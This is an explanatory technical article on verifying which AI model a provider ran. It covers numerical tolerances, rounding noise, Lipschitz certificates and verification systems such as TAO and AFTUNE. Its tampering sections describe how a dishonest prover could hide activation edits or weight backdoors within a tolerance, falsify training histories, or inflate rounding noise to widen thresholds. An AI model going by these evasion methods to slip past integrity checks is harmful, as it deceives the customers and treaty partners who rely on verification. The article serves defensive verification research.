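# What a tighter numerical tolerance buys against tampering with AI models

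## Why verifiers accept small numerical differences

In verification by recomputation, one party, the prover, runs or trains an AI model and makes a claim about it, for instance that a particular model gave a particular answer to a question. Another party, the verifier, checks the claim by repeating some of the work and comparing the results. Such a check is useful to customers of cloud services because, as Yao, Su and colleagues observed in *TAO* (2025), they cannot see which model a provider runs for them. A provider can therefore save computing time by quietly substituting a model that needs less of it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers a harder case, in which rival states have agreed to restrain AI development but do not trust each other's reports.

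Before anyone checks a claim, the prover must fix it with a commitment, a published cryptographic hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. In the protocol of Yao and colleagues, the model's owner publishes one hash for the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and another for the graph, which lists the model's operations and how they connect. For each answer, the prover then publishes a further hash that covers the weights, the graph, the input, the output, and details such as the chip type and software versions. Anyone who recomputes the answer and gets something too different can open a dispute. The two sides then split the graph into pieces, find the earliest piece on which they disagree, and repeat this on that piece until a single operation remains.

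A valid hash does not certify that a computation happened as described, a point Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) stress in *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). A prover can hash an invented record as easily as a true one, so the verifier has to redo the arithmetic. But even without tampering, two computers that do the same arithmetic often produce results that differ in the last digits.

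### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The exact result of an addition or multiplication often needs more digits than the format holds, and the machine rounds it. The usual model of this error, which Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, sets out, is

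computed(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

Here "op" is any of the four basic operations, and u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error from a single rounding. The values below come from *Mixed-precision finite element kernels and assembly* (Croci and Wells, 2024), and the decimal equivalents come from *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (Higham, 2020).

| Format | Bits | Significant binary digits | Unit roundoff u | Decimal digits, roughly |
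|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 64 | 53 | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 16 |
| float32 | 32 | 24 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 3.91 × 10⁻³ | 3 |

Language models commonly run in bfloat16, the least precise of the three formats, because it is fast. Carson lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, as 67 trillion operations a second in float64 and 1,979 trillion in bfloat16.

The order of the steps affects the result because the machine rounds after each one. Higham gives 65,536 and 66,048 as neighbouring bfloat16 numbers. Suppose a machine adds 65,536, 200 and 200, rounding each result to bfloat16. If it adds from left to right, each addition rounds back down to 65,536. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 400, and 65,536 + 400 rounds up to 66,048. The exact answer is 65,936. Two machines that add in different orders can therefore differ by 512 without either making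 a mistake.

More precise number formats reduce the effect of summation order but don't eliminate it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) added 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders and got the same result both times in float32 but different results in bfloat16. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the float32 results differed too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that order can matter even in float64, where (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

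Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry of the product is a long sum. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into parts, computes them in parallel and then combines them. Tensor cores, the GPU's matrix units, add up bfloat16 products in float32 and convert back to bfloat16 only for storage, so real errors are smaller than in the sum above. But how a GPU splits the sum depends on the chip, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices a thousand times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. It then multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 terms of up to about a million each. A user's answer can therefore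 change with the number of other people using the server, even though nothing random happens inside the chip.

Other differences come from the hardware. *Hawkeye* (Badash and colleagues, 2026) mentions rounding rules and the treatment of very small numbers, which manufacturers leave unspecified. Cankaya adds that each generation of chips uses its own built-in tables to approximate exponentials and square roots. Hardware differences also affect training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that repeating a training run on the same hardware and software produced no error when auto-tuning, which lets the software choose its fastest routine, was off, but that changing the GPU produced some error.

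A verifier could require everyone to add numbers in one agreed order, as *Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) does. Yao and colleagues reject this because they argue it would mean giving up the chip makers' mature libraries and restricting which chips a provider may use. Instead, they accept a result that is close enough to the recomputed one. The largest difference a verifier accepts is the tolerance.

### What a tolerance constrains

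Three sorts of numbers can come under a tolerance, and they give the verifier different kinds of control.

Logits, the scores a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it picks one, are the values closest to what the user sees. A tolerance on logits limits how far the prover can push the scores, but whether a push changes the text depends on the logit margin, the gap between the top two tokens' scores. Yuan and colleagues report two honest bfloat16 runs of a model that diverged. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first gap is about 0.125 in logits, which is also the spacing of bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32, so for scores of that size a single rounding step could account for the change. After such a flip, each run continues from different text, and the two outputs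 soon have little in common. Verifiers therefore usually feed the claimed text back into the model token by token and compare the scores at each position, so that one flip doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

Activations are the intermediate results that pass from one layer of the model to the next. Checking them limits how much a prover can tamper with the computation partway through, and shows the verifier where a discrepancy began. Yao and colleagues check each operation. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, check blocks of several layers and compare the recorded activations with the recomputed ones by relative L2 error, which is the length of the difference between the two vectors divided by the length of the reference vector. In local checks like these, the verifier recomputes each piece from the inputs recorded for it, so the prover is allowed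 a small new error at every piece, and these errors might add up.

A verifier needs a tolerance for weights only when it recomputes them. If the weights are a stored file, the verifier can check that their hash matches the commitment exactly. Jin and colleagues build their system on this division, checking stored data by hash and recomputed values by tolerance. To check a training step, for example, the verifier starts from a saved copy of the model, repeats the update and compares the new weights with the claimed ones, allowing for small numerical differences.

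Quantization is another source of small numerical differences. It compresses a model's weights into less precise numbers so that the model can run on smaller machines, and the party that compresses a model is often not the party that released it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that a signature on the original weights doesn't establish which compressed file a user should accept. Establishing that requires repeating the compression, which includes a small floating-point search whose result can vary with compiler settings. They examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of such files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, of which 198 were in scope, and found none that recorded the build environment. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, they reproduced seven of eight target files bit for bit after supplying a missing compiler setting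 and, for some models, the missing recipe for each group of weights. Much of the apparent noise in these files therefore came from undisclosed build information.

### Three kinds of tampering

A prover can alter a single answer while the model runs. The adversary described by Yao and colleagues knows the model, the input and the thresholds, and adds small amounts to the activations until the model picks a different token or label. It cannot change the weights without breaking the commitment. The attack affects only that answer, and the prover must repeat the work to alter another.

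Altering the weights has a more lasting effect because the change applies to every later answer. The standard example is a backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until a certain trigger appears in its input. Once the prover has committed to a weight file, any later edit fails the hash check, so the tampering has to happen in a step that produces the file, such as a training update or compression. Recomputation doesn't protect against a model that was compromised from the start. Liu and Tsai note that if the original weights contain an attack that surfaces only after compression, repeating the compression honestly reproduces the attack.

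Third, a prover can lie about how the model was trained, even if the final weights are exactly those in the commitment. Xia and colleagues describe provers that skip steps, shrink the batches, swap in a cheaper base model, change the learning rate (the size of each update), add data that nobody agreed to, or rewrite the history afterwards. Such lies can be hard to find for a reason unrelated to rounding. If a prover tampers with one step and then trains honestly from the altered model, all later steps pass the check because each is correct given its starting point. A verifier who checks ten of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of picking a single bad step, and about a 41% chance of picking at least one if there are ten. The tolerance affects only whether the verifier recognises a false step once it has picked one.

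### Honest noise and the smallest harmful change

Two quantities determine what a tolerance can achieve. Honest noise is the difference between two honest runs, and a tolerance below it rejects provers who have done nothing wrong. The smallest harmful change is the smallest numerical change, in the measure that the verifier checks, that gives an adversary what it wants. Write η for the largest honest noise, δ for the smallest harmful change and τ for the tolerance. A threshold on a single comparison does its job only if

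η ≤ τ < δ.

When δ is far above η, any τ between them lets honest provers through and stops the attack. When δ is below η, every τ either admits the attack or rejects honest provers. Lowering τ towards η stops attacks whose deviations fall between the old and new thresholds. Lowering it below η only produces false accusations, unless the verifier first reduces the noise, for example by computing in float32 or recording the batch size. If the noise falls to zero, the tolerance can too, and comparing hashes is enough.

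Whether a threshold can separate an attack from honest numerical error can depend on the number format. Jin and colleagues compared the smallest successful changes to activations with the honest error. In bfloat16, these changes were often within or close to the range of honest error, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. In float32, the honest error was three to four orders of magnitude smaller, which left a clear gap between them.

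Measured gaps of this kind can look wider than they are. Researchers estimate η from the chips and inputs they happened to test, and an untested chip may be noisier. They estimate δ from the smallest change they found with their own attack, and a better attack may reveal a smaller one. Yao and colleagues guard against the error in η, though no similar precaution exists for δ. They take the largest differences across pairs of GPU types and sample inputs and multiply them by three, which protects honest provers but also triples the room dishonest ones have to deviate.

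What a tolerance catches also depends on how the error is measured. If one number in a list of a million equal-sized numbers is doubled, the relative L2 error is 0.001, about a quarter of the unit roundoff of bfloat16, although that number has changed by 100%. A check on the largest single deviation would catch the change, but a check on the L2 error might well let it pass. δ also depends on the adversary's purpose. Tipping a near-tie between two words takes a tiny change, whereas forcing a particular unlikely word, or planting a backdoor that works on many inputs, may take a much larger one.

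One view is that a tighter threshold does little to limit an adversary unless it is zero, because harmful changes can be tiny and a capable attacker will look for ones that fit within it. Liu and Tsai provide evidence for this view. Their statistics could distinguish compiler differences between honest runs from tampering spread evenly over the weights, if there was enough tampering, but missed a targeted edit to the embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers). They therefore base their protocol on exact reproduction and treat threshold detection as a description of what might go undetected. Xia and colleagues also built their auditor on deterministic replay, and reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit.

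On the other view, a tighter threshold is worth having even if some attack still fits under it, because the attacker has fewer changes to choose from and must work harder to find one that passes. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, attacks that sometimes succeeded under loose worst-case bounds never did under tighter thresholds measured on real hardware. A tight threshold also takes away a prover's excuse for small discrepancies. Cankaya argues that unexplained rounding differences give a prover plausible deniability, since it can blame them on the hardware, and that this matters most with a covert adversary, one that cheats only when it expects to escape detection. Cankaya's remedy is to have the prover record what determines the rounding, so that the verifier can demand an exact match. The two camps largely agree on the value of exact matching, but they differ over how much a smaller,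 non-zero tolerance helps a verifier who cannot achieve it.

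## Theory: what a numerical bound guarantees about behaviour

Mathematics can settle part of the disagreement over small, non-zero tolerances. A tolerance limits the size of a change whatever method the attacker uses, and a small enough change provably leaves the model's answer the same. How small depends on where the verifier measures the change and how much the rest of the model can amplify it.

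### From logits to text

Suppose a verifier accepts logits only if each one lies within t of the recomputed value. The top token's score can then be at most t lower than the verifier found, and a rival's at most t higher, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2t. The model therefore chooses the same token whenever

logit margin > 2t.

This margin rule uses the max norm, which measures a change by the largest change in any single logit. The verifier has already recomputed the logits, so it can read off the margin and apply the rule without studying the model's inner workings. If the margin is below 2t, some permitted change gives the rival the highest logit. The near-tie between "know" and "have" has a margin of about 0.125, so a guarantee would need t below 0.0625, and the error from a single bfloat16 rounding can be that large.

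With other norms the factor changes. If the verifier limits the L2 norm of all the logit changes together to t, the fall in the top score plus the rise in the rival's can be at most √2·t, which happens when each is t/√2. A margin above √2·t therefore guarantees that the top choice stays the same. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. An L2 limit is also much stricter than a max-norm limit of the same size. If each of 100,000 logits moves by t, which a max-norm limit of t allows, the L2 norm of the change is about 316t.

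The rule covers the choice of a single token, and small changes in the scores can still produce large changes in the full text. Brau and colleagues point out that picking the highest score is a discontinuous operation in classifiers generally. When two scores pass through a tie, the output jumps from one token to the other, and the logits for the altered text can then differ from the original ones by far more than t. For a model that always takes the top token, an entire answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the smallest margin at any position exceeds 2t, however long the answer is.

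A verifier who feeds the claimed text back into the model must still accept flips within the tolerance. At each position, a dishonest prover can pick any token whose recomputed score is within 2t of the top score, and a few such picks may lead to an answer the honest model would not have given. If small margins are spread evenly, halving t halves the number of positions where the prover has a choice.

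Many services draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the bound gives a more gradual guarantee in that case. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If no logit moves by more than t, the numerator and the sum each change by a factor of at most eᵗ, so the probability changes by a factor of at most e²ᵗ. With t = 0.01, that is a change of about 2% per token. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, the factors multiply to e²⁰, about 485 million, which guarantees almost nothing. With t = 0.0001 they multiply to only 1.22, so if the limit holds at every position, no text of that length can become more than about 22% likelier. This guarantee applies to the probabilities before the draw. If the two sides fix the random numbers in advance so that the verifier can repeat the draw, a tiny change in the probabilities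 can still change which token is drawn.

### From activations and weights to logits

When the verifier checks activations or weights, it also needs to know how much the remaining computation can amplify a change before it reaches the logits. The Lipschitz constant L supplies this: a change of size e moves the output by at most L·e. Putting t = L·e into the margin rule shows that the chosen token stays the same if

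e < margin/(2L),

with both changes measured in the max norm. In the L2 norm the denominator is √2·L, the form that *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) used to train classifiers with provable resistance to altered inputs.

The value of L depends on what the prover may change. Most research concerns changes to inputs, such as the pixels of an image. A language model's input is text that the prover can commit to by hash, so the verifier needs no tolerance for it. For changes to activations, one can treat the values at some layer as the input to the rest of the model, so L covers only the later layers. *WARP* (2026), which corrects a language model's mistakes by adjusting an inner layer, uses this approach to certify a region of radius margin/(2L) around an internal representation.

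For weights, the size of the activations also matters. If a layer multiplies its activations x by a matrix W, and the prover replaces W with W + E, the layer's output changes by Ex. The L2 norm of that change is at most ‖E‖·‖x‖, where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which E can multiply a vector's length. Later layers then amplify the change as they would any other change in activations. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) notes this link between sensitivity to weight changes and sensitivity to activation changes. Because Ex depends on x, the same weight edit can have a large effect on one input and almost none on another.

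If one layer amplifies a change by at most a and the next by at most b, the two together amplify it by at most ab. In a model with 36 blocks that each amplify changes by at most 1.5, L is 1.5³⁶, or about 2.2 million. If each block amplifies changes by at most 1.1, L is only about 31. The table applies these bounds to a change of size e in the activations that enter the first block.

| Size of change e | Largest logit change, L ≈ 2.2 million | Margin needed | Largest logit change, L ≈ 31 | Margin needed |
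|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 22,000 | 44,000 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 220 | 440 | 0.0031 | 0.0062 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.000031 | 0.000062 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.00000031 | 0.00000062 |

Cutting the tolerance e a hundredfold also cuts the bound on the logits a hundredfold. But the bound certifies an answer only when it is no more than half the answer's margin. For a margin of 1 and L of 2.2 million, that requires e to be at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, so tightening it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ still certifies nothing. Rounding a number just above 1 to float32 can introduce an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the required tolerance leaves room for only about four such errors. With L of 31, e can be as large as 0.016, which is four times the corresponding rounding error in bfloat16.

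Checking every block separately makes the worst case larger, because the prover may then add a new error of size e at each block. An error after the first block passes through 35 more, an error after the second through 34, and so on. The total is at most 4.4 million times e in the 1.5 model, twice the figure for a single error. In the 1.1 model it is about 300 times e, roughly ten times the figure for a single error.

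### Why the constants are loose for transformers

Most language models are transformers, and their central operation, self-attention, has no Lipschitz constant that covers every input. Self-attention replaces each token's activations with a weighted average of values computed from all the tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens' activations, so a change to one token affects both the values being averaged and their weights.

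*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any p-norm, the family of norms that includes the L2 and max norms. For example, if two tokens have the single numbers 0 and s as their activations and all the learned weights are 1, a tiny change to the first number changes the attention output for that token by s²/4 + 1/2 times as much. This factor is 25.5 for s = 10 and 2,500.5 for s = 100, and it has no upper limit because s can be arbitrarily large.

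They also note that a finite constant exists if the activations stay within a fixed range. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this condition restricts little in practice, since a model has only finitely many possible inputs. That answers the objection that no constant exists, but the constant may still be too large to use. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, the bounds for attention grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured how length affects the local constant of an attention layer (its constant near a given input). The constant grew roughly as the fourth root of the length on real text, and as the square root on inputs built to be difficult. Making the input 16 times as long therefore roughly doubles the constant on real text and quadruples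 it on the difficult inputs.

Other parts of a transformer also raise the bound. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so even a block with a constant of 1 can double a change. Over 36 such blocks, the bound grows by a factor of about 69 billion. Layer normalization, which rescales each token's activations to a standard spread, amplifies changes more as the original spread approaches zero.

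Multiplying the layers' constants also gives a pessimistic bound. It assumes that the change one layer amplifies most comes out in exactly the form that the next layer amplifies most, which need not happen. A model with a bound of 2.2 million may therefore amplify changes very little in practice. An exact calculation would avoid this assumption, but Kim and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard even for simpler networks, so no known method handles large cases efficiently.

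### Transformers trained to have small constants

Researchers can also build a model with a small constant from the start. Newhouse and colleagues did this with transformers by removing layer normalization, rescaling the attention scores, turning each residual connection into a weighted average, and capping the weight matrices after every training step. In their bounds, the size of a change is its largest root-mean-square value over the tokens.

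The constraints greatly reduced accuracy. Among models with 145 million parameters trained on web text, one with a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. The team matched the baseline only by loosening the caps until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴ and training on four times as many tokens. With that bound and a margin of 1, the certified change would be about 10⁻²⁶⁴, far below the smallest positive number in float32, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

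Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the enormous bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from its worst case, which suggests that the bound reflects how they calculated it more than how the model behaves.

Small networks fared better. A transformer trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower prediction error than a published baseline, though that baseline may have been poorly tuned. Two small image classifiers with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 were equally accurate, at about 45%, and the one with the lower bound withstood larger changes to the images. Depth and scale seem to cause the difficulty, since the bound grows quickly with the number of layers unless the caps are very tight. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable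 in size to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

A small L gives no protection by itself. Dividing all the logits by 1,000 divides both L and every margin by 1,000, so the certified change stays the same. A verifier comparing two models should therefore compare their ratios of margin to L. To get a high ratio, the developer has to train for large margins while keeping L small, which is how the certified image classifiers are trained.

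### The least change an attacker needs

Any change that alters the chosen token must be at least margin/(2L) in size. If this minimum exceeds the tolerance, no attack within the tolerance can change the token, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the minimum is below the tolerance, it gives no evidence about whether an attack exists.

A successful attack gives the missing upper limit, because the smallest change that works can't be larger than one that already has. The calculated minimum is informative when it is close to what attacks achieve. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compared the two on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For changes with an L2 norm up to 0.141, certificates covered 46.1% of the test images and attacks succeeded on at least 33.4%. The other 20.5% remained undecided,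 even though the network was small and trained to have a useful bound. For a transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the undecided range would span hundreds of orders of magnitude.

The minimum change needed to close the gap between two tokens' scores can be calculated exactly at the last step of a language model, where the model multiplies a final vector of activations by a matrix with one row per token. A change in the vector changes the gap between tokens a and b by the dot product of that change and the row difference w_a − w_b. The smallest change that closes the gap therefore has an L2 norm of margin/‖w_a − w_b‖, where the margin is the original gap. An L2 tolerance below this value guarantees that the gap stays open, but a change of exactly this size in the right direction closes it. The earlier the layer at which the verifier measures activations, the more layers it has to bound and the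 less informative the minimum becomes.

If an attacker wants to force a particular token, the margin in the formula is the gap between the top score and that token's score. For a backdoor, a single edit to the weights must work on every input it targets, so it must be at least as large as the largest minimum edit size among those inputs. The edit must also leave the model's other answers unchanged, and a Lipschitz bound gives no estimate of how much harder that makes the task.

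### Bounds on rounding error

Theory also limits how far honest rounding can take a result, and a verifier can use that limit as a tolerance. Suppose that a machine computes a long sum and that each term goes through at most k roundings on the way. Each rounding multiplies it by a factor 1 + r, where r lies between −u and u. After k roundings, the combined factor differs from 1 by at most (1 + u)ᵏ − 1. Because (1 + u)ᵏ ≤ eᵏᵘ ≤ 1/(1 − ku) when ku is below 1, this difference is at most ku/(1 − ku). Adding up the errors of all the terms gives

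|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ku/(1 − ku) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + …).

For a plain sum of n terms, k is n − 1. In matrix multiplication each term is itself a rounded product, so k is n. The bound holds for every order of addition, so it applies to any chip that follows the standard rounding rules. But two honest machines can err in opposite directions, so their results can differ by up to twice the bound.

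The worst case requires every rounding error to be as large as possible and in the same direction. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) also gives a bound that assumes each error averages zero regardless of the errors before it. The errors then partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and their total grows with √k instead of k. For small u, the chance that the combined error exceeds λu√k is at most 2e^(−λ²/2), where λ is a safety factor chosen by the user. Yao and colleagues use λ = 4, which gives a bound of about 4u√k with at least 99.93% confidence.

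For k = 4,096 in float32, the worst-case bound is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the probabilistic bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, 16 times smaller. Both are fractions of the sum of the terms' absolute values, which can be much larger than the sum itself. If the 4,096 terms have sizes around 1 and random signs, their absolute values add up to about 4,096, while the sum is typically around 64. The bounds then allow errors of about 1 and 0.06, or 1.6% and 0.1% of the sum. If a machine kept its running total in bfloat16, ku would be 16, so the worst-case formula would not apply, and the probabilistic bound would exceed 100%. Tensor cores avoid this by keeping the total in float32.

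The confidence level applies to one sum, but a layer computes thousands. Beuzeville and colleagues cover a whole layer by multiplying the chance of failure by the number of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves no guarantee at λ = 4, but raising λ to 7 brings the layer's chance of failure below 0.1%. The assumption about averages holds under stochastic rounding, where the machine rounds up or down at random in the right proportions. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, and an adversary who chooses the data or the weights might arrange for the errors to add up.

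Beuzeville and colleagues also proved that, in a network of ordinary layers without attention, rounding has exactly the same effect on the output as changing each weight by a relative amount of up to about ku, plus a term for the activation function. In float32 with k = 4,096, ku is about 0.024%. The equivalent change varies with the input, whereas a tampered weight stays the same, but checking a single result can't distinguish the two. If a prover alters every weight in a layer by no more than the worst-case fraction, the resulting deviation always fits within the worst-case rounding bound. Under the probabilistic bound, the largest alteration certain to fit is 16 times smaller.

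Yao and colleagues apply the rounding bounds to one operation at a time because they consider it impractical to carry the bounds through a deep network.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

The Lipschitz guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed model rounds at every step. Murray points out that a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant of its own, even if the exact network does. Two inputs can be as close together as the format allows and still fall on different sides of a rounding threshold, which moves the output by a fixed amount. A larger L can't absorb that jump, so Murray subtracts rounding from the margin separately. The answer is certain to stay the same if

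computed margin − L′·e − R > 0.

L′ bounds the change in the margin itself, so it already includes the factor for two scores moving at once. R bounds the effect of rounding on the margin, both at the original input and at every input within distance e. Murray calculates R layer by layer, amplifying the error from earlier layers and adding the new rounding error.

For the small networks that Murray tested, the extra term usually reduced the share of certified inputs only slightly in float32. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the share fell from 95.7% to 95.5%. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10, from 46.1% to 18.9%, but the share rose again to 33.0% when Murray measured part of the rounding error with a float64 run instead of assuming the worst case. In float64 the extra term didn't reduce the share, and in float16 the method certified no inputs. In a series of networks for a physics task,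 the drop grew from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points as the layers widened from 128 to 1,024 units. Language models have wider layers than that and often run in bfloat16, whose unit roundoff is eight times that of float16. They also contain attention, which the method doesn't cover.

Murray also tested whether leaving out the rounding term matters. For three normally trained image classifiers, a search within the distances usually used to test these models found no image that the float32 network classified differently from a certified test image. False certificates existed only for specially constructed inputs and for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

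The result changed when the adversary controlled the weights. Murray altered the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The exact-arithmetic certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search proved 24 of those approvals wrong. Similarly altered classifiers for clothing and CIFAR-10 lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and 2.5% and 7.9% of their certificates, respectively, turned out to be false. Murray's own method certified nothing on the altered models, so it rejected all of these false certificates.

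Whoever supplies the weights therefore partly controls the size of the rounding error. If a dishonest developer makes a model noisy on purpose, a verifier who sets the tolerance by measuring that model's noise could set it very wide.

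## How large honest numerical noise is

Theoretical bounds on rounding error are usually much larger than the error in real computations, because they cover unlikely worst cases. To find the tightest tolerance that still accepts honest provers, a verifier therefore has to measure how much honest runs differ. The difference depends on the number format, how much of the model the verifier recomputes, and how similar the prover's and verifier's computers are.

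### TAO: measuring every operation

Yao and colleagues built TAO for models whose weights are public. A provider's answer becomes final unless someone who has recomputed it objects within a set time. An objection starts a search that narrows the dispute to one operation. If the claimed result for that operation falls outside the theoretical rounding bound, the provider loses. If it falls within the bound, a small committee recomputes the operation and votes on whether the result meets a tighter limit based on measurements.

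The measured limits come from a calibration before the model goes into service. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model in float32 on four Nvidia GPUs: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. They then took these steps for every operation:

1. For each input and each pair of GPUs, they subtracted one output from the other, element by element, and recorded the absolute and relative differences.
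2. They sorted the differences and read off a percentile profile: the smallest difference, the median, the 99th percentile, the largest and so on.
3. At each percentile, they kept the highest value from any pair of GPUs and any input. Four GPUs make six pairs, so each value is the highest of 300.
4. They multiplied the values by three as a safety margin and added them to the model's commitment, so that nobody can change them during a dispute.

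Percentiles let the verifier compare outputs of different sizes, since a longer input produces more elements. They also restrict the prover more than a single maximum does. Suppose honest runs differ by at most 10⁻⁵ in any element, with a median difference of 10⁻⁶. A prover who shifts every element by 10⁻⁵ would pass a check on the maximum but fail the check on the median, even with the threefold margin.

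Typical errors were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. For the two transformers, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds, mainly because real rounding errors have mixed signs and partly cancel.

| Model | Measured error per operation | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | At most 10⁻⁶ for 80% of operations | Around 10⁻³ for 69% of operations |
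| Qwen3-8B (language model) | Mostly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Mostly 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | Around 10⁻⁵ | Around 10⁻⁵, with more large values |

The average error stayed roughly flat from the first operation to the last, apart from isolated spikes. Honest errors therefore don't grow with depth the way worst-case Lipschitz bounds allow. Errors from tampering could still grow that way, because rounding errors point in more or less arbitrary directions, while an adversary can choose the direction that later layers amplify most.

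The thresholds caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs per model, even without the threefold margin. The true rate of false disputes for each model could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Yao and colleagues also found that leaving out any one input changed their estimates by no more than 2% for nine in ten operations. But they reported this for medians over the inputs, at the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles of the error. The thresholds use maxima over the inputs, which are usually less stable, and an honest prover is most likely to exceed the limits at the top of the error profile, above those percentiles.

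### AFTUNE: recomputing blocks in trusted hardware

Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for models whose weights the provider keeps secret. The client can't recompute anything itself, so the checks run on the provider's premises in a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. The one in their tests had 16 GB of memory, too little for a large model. AFTUNE therefore divides the model into blocks of a few layers, and the provider records and hashes the activations that pass between them. After the provider commits to these records, the client picks some blocks at random. The trusted hardware recomputes each one from its recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output by relative L2 error.

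AFTUNE measures honest noise as the difference between the results of a GPU and a CPU doing the same work. For inference, this noise fell by three to four orders of magnitude from bfloat16 to float32. The formats alone would suggest a drop of nearly five, since their unit roundoffs differ by a factor of 65,536. The drop is probably smaller because GPUs already add up bfloat16 products in float32, which avoids much of the error that bfloat16 would otherwise cause. Float64 made the noise negligible, but Jin and colleagues recommend float32 as the minimum for checking inference.

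Longer blocks gave larger errors because rounding differences accumulated over more layers. In training, the error in the recomputed weights also rose with both the number of layers and the number of training steps in a block. This doesn't necessarily contradict TAO's flat profile, because the two teams measured error differently. Yao and colleagues averaged the error over elements and plotted it on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling is easy to miss. Jin and colleagues used the relative L2 error, which gives more weight to the largest deviations.

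### From rounding differences to different text

Yuan and colleagues measured how much honest noise changes a model's answers. They ran each of four language models in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The models always output the top-scoring token, so in exact arithmetic each model would have given the same answer to a question in all 12 configurations.

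In bfloat16, more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems diverged at some point. In float32, only 2.2% did, and usually later in the text. This model, which reasons at length before it answers, also showed the largest effect on accuracy. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, or nearly three problems, and zero in float32. The length of its answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. A verifier who only compared texts would therefore reject most honest bfloat16 runs of a reasoning model.

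Comparing scores on the same text gives a much better measure of the noise. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the logit margin at each position between pairs of GPUs, using an A100, an L40S and an H100, until their output tokens differed. In bfloat16, the margin typically changed by 0.063 between GPUs. With float32 computation, the median change was 0.000018 between the A100 and the L40S, and 0.000036 between either of those and the H100. These changes are about three and a half orders of magnitude smaller, in line with AFTUNE's measurements on activations.

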